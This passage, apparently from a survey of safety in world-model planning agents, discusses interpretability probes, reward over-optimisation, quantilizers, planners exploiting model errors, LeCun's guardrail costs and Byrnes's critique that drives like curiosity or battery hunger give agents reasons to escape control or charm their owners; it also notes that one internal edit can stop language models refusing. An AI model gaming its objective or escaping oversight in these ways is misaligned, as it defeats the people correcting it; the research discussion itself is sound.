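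The equivalent test for a planner is to change its surroundings or its goal. Kazantzidis and colleagues widened and narrowed the road, enlarged the car and sent it round the track in reverse. A test of this kind revealed the reliance on colour. The greenhouse vent experiment is similar because it uses an agent's choices between goals to infer the agent's predictions.

Such tests are slower to build, because each needs a simulator or a physical set-up. They also find only the weaknesses the tester thinks to look for. A tester who changed one colour at a time would have missed the problem with the car. However, a planner with a separate cost module allows a test that a language model doesn't. An engineer could photograph a dummy lying beside the heater, encode the picture and check whether the cost goes up, without running the agent.

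### Looking inside the latent state

Interpretability, the study of what a network represents internally, depends least on language as an interface because its tools work on lists of numbers, which world models also contain.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a known quantity from a network's internal state. They often report its accuracy as R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that researchers haven't named in advance. As *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites their activity as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, and each entry tends to match one recognisable concept. The paper applies this method to networks that drive cars, which shows that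 the method can work without text.

The nearest equivalent for a JEPA may be *LpWM* (2026), which builds sparsity into the world model during training. In its representations, the active entries indicated the kind of motion under way, and their sizes gave the details. The sparse model also planned better than a dense one on a pushing task when both had medium-sized predictors, so making a model more readable doesn't always reduce its performance, at least on small problems.

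#### What probes have recovered

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder. In each pair of test videos, one showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing. Probes on the early layers did no better than chance at identifying the impossible video. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. Probes could detect speed from the first layers, but they could detect direction of motion only from the depth at which they could also detect impossible events.

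Other results are less encouraging. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found strong representations of camera motion in V-JEPA 2 but no robust ones of intuitive physics, so it is still disputed how reliably the model represents physics. Maes and colleagues found that probes did poorly at recovering a block's orientation from LeWorldModel and the two other world models it was compared with.

Researchers also try to steer networks by editing their internal state. In language models, an edit along a single direction can often stop the model from refusing requests. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 represented direction of motion across about 40 to 50 directions in the network's internal state, at the depth where it became readable. After they edited one of these, the motion decoded by a probe was still more than 80 degrees from the target. Editing all of them brought it within half a degree.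 They used videos of a simulated ball and did not test whether the edits would change how a robot acts.

#### Readable and used

A probe can miss information that a model uses, or find information that the model doesn't use. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu et al., 2026) demonstrated both in a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. During contact with an object, a probe recovered very little about its drag (R² of 0.12). Yet the glide distances the model predicted fell as drag increased, at almost exactly the right rate. In another version, extra training targets let a probe recover drag almost perfectly, but the predicted glides became longer as drag increased, when they should have become shorter.

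A probe on the greenhouse agent could detect a worker next to the heater even if the planner's predictions didn't take the worker into account. Language models have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that researchers can't tell what a feature causes from its activity alone, and have to intervene on the feature to find out.

Some information may not be in the latent state. In Tan and colleagues' simulation, a model received touch readings, but its latent state held no readable trace of stiffness until it was also trained to predict touch, which raised R² to 0.50. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a DreamerV3-style model on scenes governed by four hidden variables. A probe recovered little about them (R² of 0.10) when the model had to predict a single value that combined them, but R² was 0.765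 when it had to predict all four. Training a model to reconstruct images can also make it store such variables, if each frame shows them.

MuZero's hidden state looks like the hardest case for probing, because it has to support only predictions of reward, value and policy. A language model learns about deception and injury from what people write, so it has representations of them that a probe could detect. A world model trained without human text is unlikely to represent either unless its training targets depend on them.

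#### Plans and errors inside an agent

Nearly all the properties these probes recovered are physical, but two studies looked for properties of the agent itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searched for plans in an agent that learned from reward and had no separate world model. It probed for concepts that a plan would need, tracked how the apparent plans formed and changed, and checked that they influenced the agent's actions. Researchers could search for plans in Dreamer's actor in a similar way.

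In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) looked for a sign that a small Dreamer-type model's recent predictions had gone wrong. In a cart-and-pole task, a probe's score closely followed a running count of recent surprises, with a memory of about 13 steps. Aadithiyan then used the score to decide when the model should check a real observation instead of relying on its own prediction. This method caught more of the bad moments than a threshold on reconstruction error did on two of three control tasks, and fewer on the third.

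Aadithiyan also claims that the model uses this signal, but the evidence for that is weaker. Removing the direction that a probe reads will almost automatically lower the probe's score. The effect persisted over later steps, but the model's next-step predictions didn't clearly change in any of five training runs. The model had only about 12 million parameters, and the probe's main test gave a clean result on only one task. Still, a warning that the world model has lost track would be useful in a planner, and this one doesn't require language.

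| Method | What it relies on | Nearest equivalent for a world-model planner | Evidence that the equivalent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (RLHF) | Behaviour that people can see and compare | A reward model trained on pairs of clips, which the planner then maximises | Promising but small: one driving game, with a decoder to show the clips (Kazantzidis and colleagues) |
| Written principles | A text interface, and concepts learned from human text | A person or language model labels clips using ranked rules | Limited: labelling unsafe clips kept a car off the grass, which is far narrower than a constitution |
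| Readable chain of thought | Reasoning carried out in text, and pretraining that makes the text readable | A record of plans, predicted states and costs, translated into pictures or words | Weak: latent states hold reportable information, but the translator may add its own (*Probing the Latent World*) |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Access to internal states, and concepts that training has put there | The same tools applied to latent states | Good for some physical quantities, early for plans and prediction errors, untested in these studies for harm or deception |
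| Behavioural tests by prompt | A text interface, and a model that can make sense of described situations | Altered scenes and goals, or direct tests of the cost module | Altered scenes exposed a reliance on colour in the driving game; the direct test of the cost module is only a proposal |

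## Is explicit planning more dangerous than imitation?

None of the methods in the previous section gives a system a perfect objective, and the harm from a flawed one depends on how the system uses it. A planner carries out the highest-scoring plan, so it tends to find plans that the score overrates. An imitator mostly does what people would do, so it follows an overrated plan only about as often as people do. This is the main argument that explicit planning is more dangerous than imitation. It holds for pure planners and pure imitators, but most real systems combine planning and imitation.

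### How a search finds errors

Suppose a planner gives each plan a the score

score(a) = true value(a) + error(a).

The error can come from the world model, which may predict the wrong result, or from the objective, which may misvalue a correctly predicted result. The planner has access only to the total score. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of a large error.

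Suppose that one in 10,000 of the greenhouse plans a grower might choose heats the thermometer instead of the greenhouse, and that this faulty plan has the highest score. A system that draws one plan at random picks the faulty one with probability 0.0001. A system that draws n plans and chooses the one with the highest score picks the faulty plan if it is drawn at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. That is about 1% for 100 plans, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000.

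The same arithmetic can favour the planner, because searching makes a mistake more common if the score rewards it but rarer if the score penalises it. Suppose growers forget to switch on the heater one night in 100, and the score correctly rates this as terrible. An imitator would leave the heater off about as often. A planner that compares ten plans would leave it off only if all ten did, which would practically never happen.

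Errors in the world model and errors in the objective cause different kinds of failure. Suppose a planner is meant to keep tomatoes warm in a greenhouse. Its world model might wrongly predict that a plan will heat the greenhouse, in which case the thermometer will show that the plan failed. If its objective instead rewards a high thermometer reading, the planner might heat only the thermometer, and the plan would work as predicted while the tomatoes froze. A better world model makes the first kind of failure rarer, but it also helps the planner find plans that exploit the objective.

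Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this concern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it judges only outcomes, and deontological if it judges actions directly, as training to imitate people does. Under their conditions, nearly every fixed consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and specifying a safe one would take an impractically large amount of information. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

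The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximises its objective exactly, which no existing planner does. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The risk therefore depends on how far the agent optimises its objective. Giving up consequentialist objectives altogether would also have a drawback, because they let a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer reward an agent for curing it.

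### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge divides these systems more precisely in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from his time at the AI company Conjecture. A direct optimiser responds to each new situation by searching for the action that scores best. An amortised optimiser learns from many past situations and their solutions, then produces an answer in a single pass through a network. The term "amortised" comes from accounting, because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many answers that each require little.

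The two would behave differently even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the highest-scoring plan, however strange, and could behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it had done before. The amortised optimiser would reproduce the pattern of solutions in its training data more and more exactly. Millidge therefore argues that designers can control a direct optimiser only through the score, but can also control an amortised one by choosing its training data. He thinks amortised systems are probably much safer for this reason, though he expects advanced AI to combine both.

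His distinction doesn't match the one between systems with and without a world model. LeWorldModel searches at run time, so it is a direct optimiser. Dreamer's actor is amortised, although it learned inside a world model. MuZero is both, because a trained policy guides its tree search. A language model is amortised, but a developer adds direct optimisation by sampling 100 answers from it and keeping the one a reward model scores highest.

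A policy can also be amortised without being learned by imitation. Dreamer's actor learned whatever earned reward in imagined experience, including behaviour that earned reward only because the world model was wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that such a policy can keep biases from its imagined training even if it never uses the world model again.

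LeCun's agent is a direct optimiser whenever it runs its full planning cycle. Commenters on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed over whether it would count as a utility maximiser, since the configurator can change the weights in the cost between tasks. The answer matters little to whether the planner exploits errors, because it minimises the current cost in each cycle.

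### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitation and search. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one of the remaining actions at random. At q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

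Every action the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. For any harm that is never negative, this gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

With q = 0.1, the chance of choosing the faulty greenhouse plan is at most 0.001, ten times the imitator's chance. The chance reaches that limit because the faulty plan has the highest score. The limit holds even if the grower doesn't know which plans are faulty. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy with the same protection has a higher expected score.

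Taking the best of n draws has a similar cap, because n draws are at most n times as likely as one draw to include any given plan. Choosing the best of ten is therefore about as safe as q = 0.1 in this example. The protection weakens as n grows, and disappears if the planner generates plans that the base distribution would never produce.

The bound depends on several assumptions.

- The base distribution has to be safe already. If people cause a disaster in one case in 100, a cap of ten times that is no comfort.
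- The quantilizer has to draw from that distribution. A model that imitates growers badly may give a reckless plan far more weight than they would.
- The cap applies to a single decision. At 0.001 per decision, 1,000 independent decisions carry a 63% chance of at least one faulty choice, compared with about 10% for the imitator. If harm takes ten particular actions in a row, and each becomes ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become ten billion times as likely.

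MIRI reports that Taylor herself found quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) examines when quantilization is better than its alternatives. If hidden losses have a known limit, a designer may do better to optimise fully. If even ordinary human actions can have unlimited hidden losses, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizing makes sense between these cases, when doing somewhat better than a person is enough and human behaviour already avoids the serious mistakes. Carey wrote that it was still unclear whether any important task meets these conditions. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

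A world-model planner also needs a source of human-like actions before it can quantilize. LeWorldModel starts with random actions, so it has no such source. The actions LeWAM proposes are closer to one, but its planner then adjusts them freely.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Language-model developers use a looser limit on distance from the original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. This is zero when two policies choose every answer with the same probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 from its base distribution, but a KL limit of 2.3 is much weaker than the quantilizer's cap because it applies to an average over all answers. A policy within that limit could raise the probability of the faulty greenhouse plan from 0.0001 to about 0.32.

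Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model moves further from its starting point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

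They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly it later backfires. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when the model compares about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 at about 22,000 answers and to zero at about 24 million, even though the chosen answers' scores from the small reward model keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

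Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that skip the separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

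A newer study asks how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let M be the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

More optimisation therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, it may exploit the reward model's errors. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit, but doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons.

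Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the comparisons contained no errors, and about 95% to 96% when they did. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several tests, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root.

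None of the systems in these studies had a separate world model or planned in an environment. Both best-of-n, which optimises directly, and reinforcement learning, which amortises optimisation, over-optimised the reward. Training a policy on reward therefore doesn't protect it from over-optimisation, the problem that makes planners risky, and explicit planning differs more sharply from pure imitation than from trained policies in general.

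### When planners exploit their world model

Gradient-based planners, which adjust each action in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost, readily exploit errors in the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) compared the cost that a world model predicted with the cost in the simulator. On a maze task, a gradient planner kept lowering the predicted cost while the real cost hardly improved. The cross-entropy method, which LeWorldModel also uses, had almost no gap between predicted and real cost.

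Agrawal and colleagues then retrained the world model on examples disturbed to make its predictions as wrong as possible. After this, the gradient planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Retraining on the planner's own failed plans did not help in the same way. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. It blocks gradients through the predicted states, so the planner can't lower the cost by finding states where the world model behaves oddly.

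The cross-entropy method was less robust than it had seemed in the maze. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested it on several released world models, including LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder. In each of 30 rounds, the planner sampled 300 plans and kept the best 30. After every round, the researchers ran its current plan in the simulator.

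On Wall, a task in which the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, this failure rate was between 14% and 68%. With DINO-WM on the maze it was zero, which agrees with the earlier result and suggests that the maze was an easy case.

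Each round keeps the top tenth of the plans, as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does, but the next round starts from those plans. If each round sampled exactly from the best tenth of the previous round's distribution, the cap on harm would rise tenfold each time, and after 30 rounds it would be too large to be useful. The real method samples from a smooth distribution fitted to the top plans, so it can also reach plans outside the original distribution.

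These failures were harmless and happened in simulators. Most of the tests also ran each plan in full, and replanning along the way would have corrected some of the errors. But replanning doesn't remove the problem completely. When LeWorldModel replanned while moving a cube with a robot arm, a fix aimed at plans that exploit the model's errors still raised its success rate from 70% to 81%.

That repair, the round-trip check, works backwards from the world model's predictions. In the greenhouse, a rise from 16 °C to 19 °C in an hour implies full heat. If the plan sets the heat to low, the two don't match, and the planner penalizes the plan. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to make this comparison for blocks of five actions. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%, added at most 3.1% to planning time in their tests, and required no change to the world model.

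#### Pessimism about uncertain predictions

A more common remedy is pessimism, which makes a plan look worse when its predictions are uncertain:

pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λ × uncertainty.

One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several world models and measure how far they disagree. Suppose the best sound plan for the greenhouse has a cost of 5 and a faulty one has a cost of 3, but the models disagree by half a degree about the sound plan and by four degrees about the faulty one. With λ = 1, the costs become 5.5 and 7, and the planner chooses the sound plan. A larger λ gives more protection but also rules out good plans that are unfamiliar.

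Pessimism helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high for the plans that fail. Tian and colleagues tested several measures of how unfamiliar a predicted future looked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.63 at telling failed plans from successful ones. The planner had already selected futures that looked like reaching the goal. On the Wall task, the predicted end of all but one failed plan was as close to the training data as a real camera frame was.

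Disagreement between models could be a better signal, but models trained on the same data may make the same errors. The plans that failed on Wall exploited position labels in the training data that didn't match the pictures, and several models trained on those labels would probably have agreed on the same wrong prediction. After the researchers retrained the world model on corrected labels, it reached 82%. Wang and colleagues add that uncertainty estimates can become unreliable when conditions change, and that accurate confidence doesn't correct a badly specified cost function. However heavily the planner penalizes uncertainty, it will still warm the thermometer if every model correctly predicts a high reading.

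### Policies that plan internally

The argument for imitation assumes that a trained policy doesn't search. Three studies suggest that some networks without an explicit planner learn to plan anyway.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess program Leela, which proposes a move without a tree search. They ran the network on one position, replaced its internal activity on a single square with activity from a slightly different position, and measured how much the network's chosen move changed. Replacing the activity had an unusually large effect on squares that would matter only later in the best line of play. In positions where Leela found one clearly best line, a simple probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

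The study of emergent planning by Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), mentioned in the previous section, examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Using probes on the agent's network, the researchers could read the direction from which the agent would later step onto each square and the direction in which it would push a box off that square. These plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the network, the agent usually followed it.

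*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which internal features influenced the model's words as it completed a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", became active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

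The planning in these cases was small in scale, covering a few chess moves, one puzzle or one line of verse. None of the studies shows a network comparing thousands of alternatives and choosing the one with the highest score. Millidge suggests that planning within a single pass through a network is probably limited, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and a search needs many. But a language model that writes out its reasoning can build each passage on the last, which he regards as a basic form of direct optimisation.

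Internal planning could appear in world-model agents too. One commenter on the LeCun post argued that a built-in planner reduces an agent's need to develop a hidden one, while another replied that every module might benefit from becoming an optimiser. No experiment on a complete agent has settled this.

Leading language models are also no longer pure imitators, because developers train them further with reinforcement learning. A reward for passing a software test depends on the outcome, not on whether a person would have written the code that way. Such an objective is consequentialist in Marklund and colleagues' sense, and they say their results apply to any objective produced by current industrial training methods. So comparing a future planner with today's language models partly means comparing two kinds of reward optimiser.

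### What the comparison turns on

How dangerous a system is depends on how strongly it optimises, how well its score measures what people want, and how far it can move from human behaviour. Real systems combine these factors in different ways.

| System | Where the optimisation happens | What it optimises | What keeps it near human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model after pretraining only | In training | Accurate prediction of human text | Imitation is the whole objective |
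| Language model after heavy reinforcement learning | In training, and to some extent in written reasoning | Reward models and checks on results | Its starting point, and often a KL penalty |
| Dreamer 4 | In training, inside the world model | Predicted reward | Its starting point, and a penalty for leaving the imitation policy |
| LeWAM | At run time, in a short search | Distance to a picture of the goal | Starting proposals that resemble recorded actions |
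| DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method | At run time, over 9,000 sampled plans | Distance to a picture of the goal | Nothing in the search itself |

Dreamer 4 plans without searching at run time and stays fairly close to human play, so it may be safer in this respect than a language model trained with much more reinforcement learning on a poor reward. A planner with an accurate score and few options may also be safer than a person. In chess or Go, for example, the score is exactly right, so searching harder only makes the program play better.

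In open-ended work the score is never exactly right, which gives explicit planning a disadvantage that good training can't remove. An operator can increase the search after the safety tests by giving the planner more time, without changing any learned parameters. Language models that reason in text share some of this problem, but a policy that acts in a single pass does not. On the Wall task, a tester who stopped the search after 11 rounds would have measured 56% success, but the same system would have succeeded only 28% of the time for a user who let it run for 60 rounds.

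## Can built-in guardrails make a planning agent safe?

LeCun thinks that planning makes an agent easier to control. If an agent chooses its actions only by minimising a cost, adding a term for harm to that cost affects how it makes every choice. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, he described such systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

He contrasts them with language models, which he considers uncontrollable. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token repairs an earlier one, which isn't true of models that check their own reasoning. His stronger objection is that fine-tuning makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't give the model a separate part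 that compares each answer with a fixed rule.

### The proposal

In LeCun's design, the planner searches for the action sequence that minimises

F = T(s(N)) + Σₜ [w₁G₁(s(t)) + w₂G₂(s(t)) + …],

where s(t) is the state predicted for step t. T is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal. Each G is a guardrail objective, and each w is its weight. The sum runs over every predicted step, so a plan that passes through a dangerous state on the way to a good result still pays for it. The planner also does more than reject dangerous plans, because minimising F means looking for a way to do the task without the harm.

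LeCun extends this to long tasks by planning at several levels, with guardrails at each. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the upper level sets the goal of getting to the airport and the lower level works out how to find a taxi. When the world model can't predict a single outcome, the planner can choose the plan with the best worst-case outcome instead of the best average outcome.

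The guardrails belong to the immutable intrinsic cost. Meta AI's summary of the design includes violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" in this cost. The critic, by contrast, has to learn. It takes a stored state and adjusts itself to reduce

(IC(s(t + δ)) − TC(s(t)))²,

the squared difference between the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later and its own estimate (TC). The guardrails judge the states within the plan, and the critic estimates what they would register afterwards.

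The design in LeCun's 2022 paper has two gaps. The configurator sets the guardrails' weights, so a guardrail could stay fixed but have no effect because its weight fell to zero. Reflex actions also bypass the cost module. A designer could close both gaps by fixing the weights and checking every reflex before the agent acts, though the check would make reflexes slower.

LeCun doesn't expect anyone to write perfect guardrails at the first attempt. He has compared the work to making jets and cars safe, which took engineers decades of building, testing and improving. In the Harvard lecture he proposed solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and pointed out that people already design objectives for one another by making laws. He also wants open-source systems to share their guardrails. But anyone who can edit an open-source program can delete its guardrails, so they are immutable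 only in the sense that the agent's own learning can't change them.

The lecture claims that guardrails can make these systems "safe by construction". It also lists planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, including how to prevent bad plans in uncertain parts of the space.

### A worker in the greenhouse

Suppose an agent is planning how to heat a greenhouse while a worker kneels behind a bench to repair a pipe. Plan A heats the greenhouse slowly and harms nobody, at a task cost of 10. Plan B blows hot air across the bench and burns the worker, at a task cost of 2. The guardrail should score this harm as 1, but it scores it as 0.05 because it was trained on people standing upright. A variant of plan B closes the blinds first, which makes the worker even harder to recognise.

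| Plan | Harms the worker | Guardrail score | Task cost | Total at weight 100 | Total at weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Yes | 0.05 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| B with the blinds closed | Yes | 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the planner compares only A and B, it chooses B at weight 100 and A at weight 200. The higher weight only seems to solve the problem, because a longer search finds the variant, which beats A with a total of 4. The guardrail hasn't changed, and the planner has minimised its objective as intended.

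A harmful plan with a task cost of 2 beats plan A whenever its weight multiplied by its guardrail score is below 8. That means a score below 0.04 at weight 200, or below 0.0008 at weight 10,000. The grower can't keep raising the weight, because that also raises the penalty from false alarms. At weight 10,000, a false score of 0.001 on plan A would double its total to 20. With enough false alarms, the plan with the lowest total may be to leave the heater off and let the crop freeze.

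A hard limit rejects every plan whose guardrail score is too high. Under a weighted sum, a large enough saving can outweigh even a harm that the guardrail scores correctly. At weight 200, a burn adds a penalty of 200, so the planner would accept it to avoid a frost penalty of 300. A hard limit of 0.02 would rule out the burn regardless of the saving, but the variant scores 0.01, so it would pass.

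### Limits on harm in simulators

Constrained reinforcement learning trains agents under a limit of this kind. The agent maximises reward while keeping its average harm below a limit d. A common method treats the weight on harm, λ, as a number to adjust during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured harm − d)).

The small number η sets how fast λ changes. While the agent causes more harm than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty for harm grows. Once harm falls below the limit, λ falls. The designer sets the limit and training finds the weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess whether a weight of 100 or 200 is enough.

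SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds this method to a Dreamer agent and uses the world model to predict harm as well as reward. It reached nearly zero safety cost on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulations where robots must reach goals without touching hazards. Some of its agents worked from camera images alone. The result supports LeCun's basic idea, since a planner that receives an accurate measure of harm can learn to avoid harm and still do its task.

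However, the simulator defines every hazard and reports every violation during training. A greenhouse has no such signal for burns or distress, so people would have to supply it, and their mistakes would matter, as they did in the driving game described earlier. A limit on average harm also allows rare but serious harm. If a burn counts as 1, an agent that burns someone one night in 100 meets a limit of 0.01 per night.

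### Byrnes's critique

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of brain-like AI, asks what code would go into the intrinsic cost. He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves this problem first.

#### Drives that work against control

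LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost might include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that all three give an agent reasons to escape control. If a robot's cost rises as its battery runs down, it can lower its expected cost by ensuring that nobody can withhold power. It might charm its owners into recharging it, or find a way to recharge without asking them. A curious agent would benefit from not needing permission to try new things.

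Removing these drives wouldn't be enough. The agent may need curiosity to work at all, and LeCun lists curiosity objectives, meant to improve the world model, among the problems to solve. Control also helps an agent achieve useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell. Byrnes thinks treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. People whose hunger and curiosity are satisfied tend to cooperate because they also have motives such as kindness and respect for norms. A sociopath also gets hungry and curious but may not return kindness.

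In the Harvard lecture, LeCun answers that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, even in humans. But Byrnes's argument requires only a cost function that the agent can lower by gaining control, not a desire to dominate.

#### Writing care for people into the cost

LeCun also suggests giving the agent social drives, such as finding human joy and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He gives no code for them, so Byrnes describes how a developer might try to build one.

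1. The developer records video from a robot's cameras.
2. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain.
3. The developer combines the ratings into one score, counting pain as negative.
4. A neural network learns to predict the score from a frame.
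5. The developer freezes the network and puts it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines people strapped to beds on endless heroin drips, so delirious that they keep thanking the robot. This scene could get the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and a score of zero for pain. He grants that the agent wouldn't necessarily try to bring it about, just as he isn't trying to get heroin himself, but he claims that nobody has a strong reason to expect it not to try.

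#### Two generalisations under pressure

The score has to be accurate for scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic has to be accurate for plans unlike those the agent has tried. In the greenhouse, the score fails if it doesn't detect a kneeling worker. The critic fails if the worker collapses from heat an hour after the plan ends and the critic was trained only on nights when nobody collapsed.

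The agent's search makes both problems harder, because a search for low cost also finds errors that lower the cost. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that edits films of happy people and discovers that a strange texture makes the score jump. The critic has a similar weakness when the agent considers very unusual plans, such as ones that use new technology. If a plan exploited an error in the critic, the agent would rate it as an excellent solution.

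Byrnes considers two remedies. The first, a penalty for unfamiliar plans, might help, but he expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. The tests of planners described earlier also cast doubt on this remedy, because failed plans and successful ones often had similar unfamiliarity scores. The second is to interpret the trained critic. If researchers could do this well enough, they could compare its motives directly with what the designers intended, and the intrinsic cost wouldn't have to be perfect.

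#### Trial and error

LeCun and Byrnes disagree most about whether developers can discover these failures by testing. The comparison with jets assumes that an engine tested in enough conditions will behave in much the same way in service. A planner, unlike an engine, searches for options, and with more time it may find plans that its testers never saw. LeCun's approach has some support, because early planners are weak, their mistakes mostly do little harm, and researchers have already fixed some of them, for example by using the round-trip check to correct plans that exploited a world model.

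Byrnes worries that the repair could take a long time, even with trial and error. If developers finish every other part of the agent first, they may know how to build a powerful, indifferent system before anyone knows how to build a kind one. He compares this to bioengineering an intelligent new species and treating whether it will care about people as a detail to settle later.

Human kindness is the best evidence that a solution exists, though Byrnes warns that kindness may depend on growing up in a human body and community. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but says nobody knows what those lines are.

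### Guardrails that read latent states

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost wouldn't receive raw video. LeCun's paper supports the objection, since the cost module takes in states from the perception module or the world model. If those states already separate people from machinery, a harm score might be more reliable in new scenes.

Byrnes replied that this could reduce the first generalisation problem but wouldn't affect the second. It could also make labelling harder. Suppose a person feels physically well but is distressed, and the latent state represents only one of these facts. The correct label then depends on which one it represents, and a human labeller can't tell that from a list of numbers.

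Another commenter proposed a self-supervised model trained on video of people, with a small classifier on top to predict how a person would feel. Byrnes agreed that this would be sensible engineering, but he had already assumed that developers would use good methods to train the score. The hard part is keeping the score reliable when the planner's search tends to find its errors.

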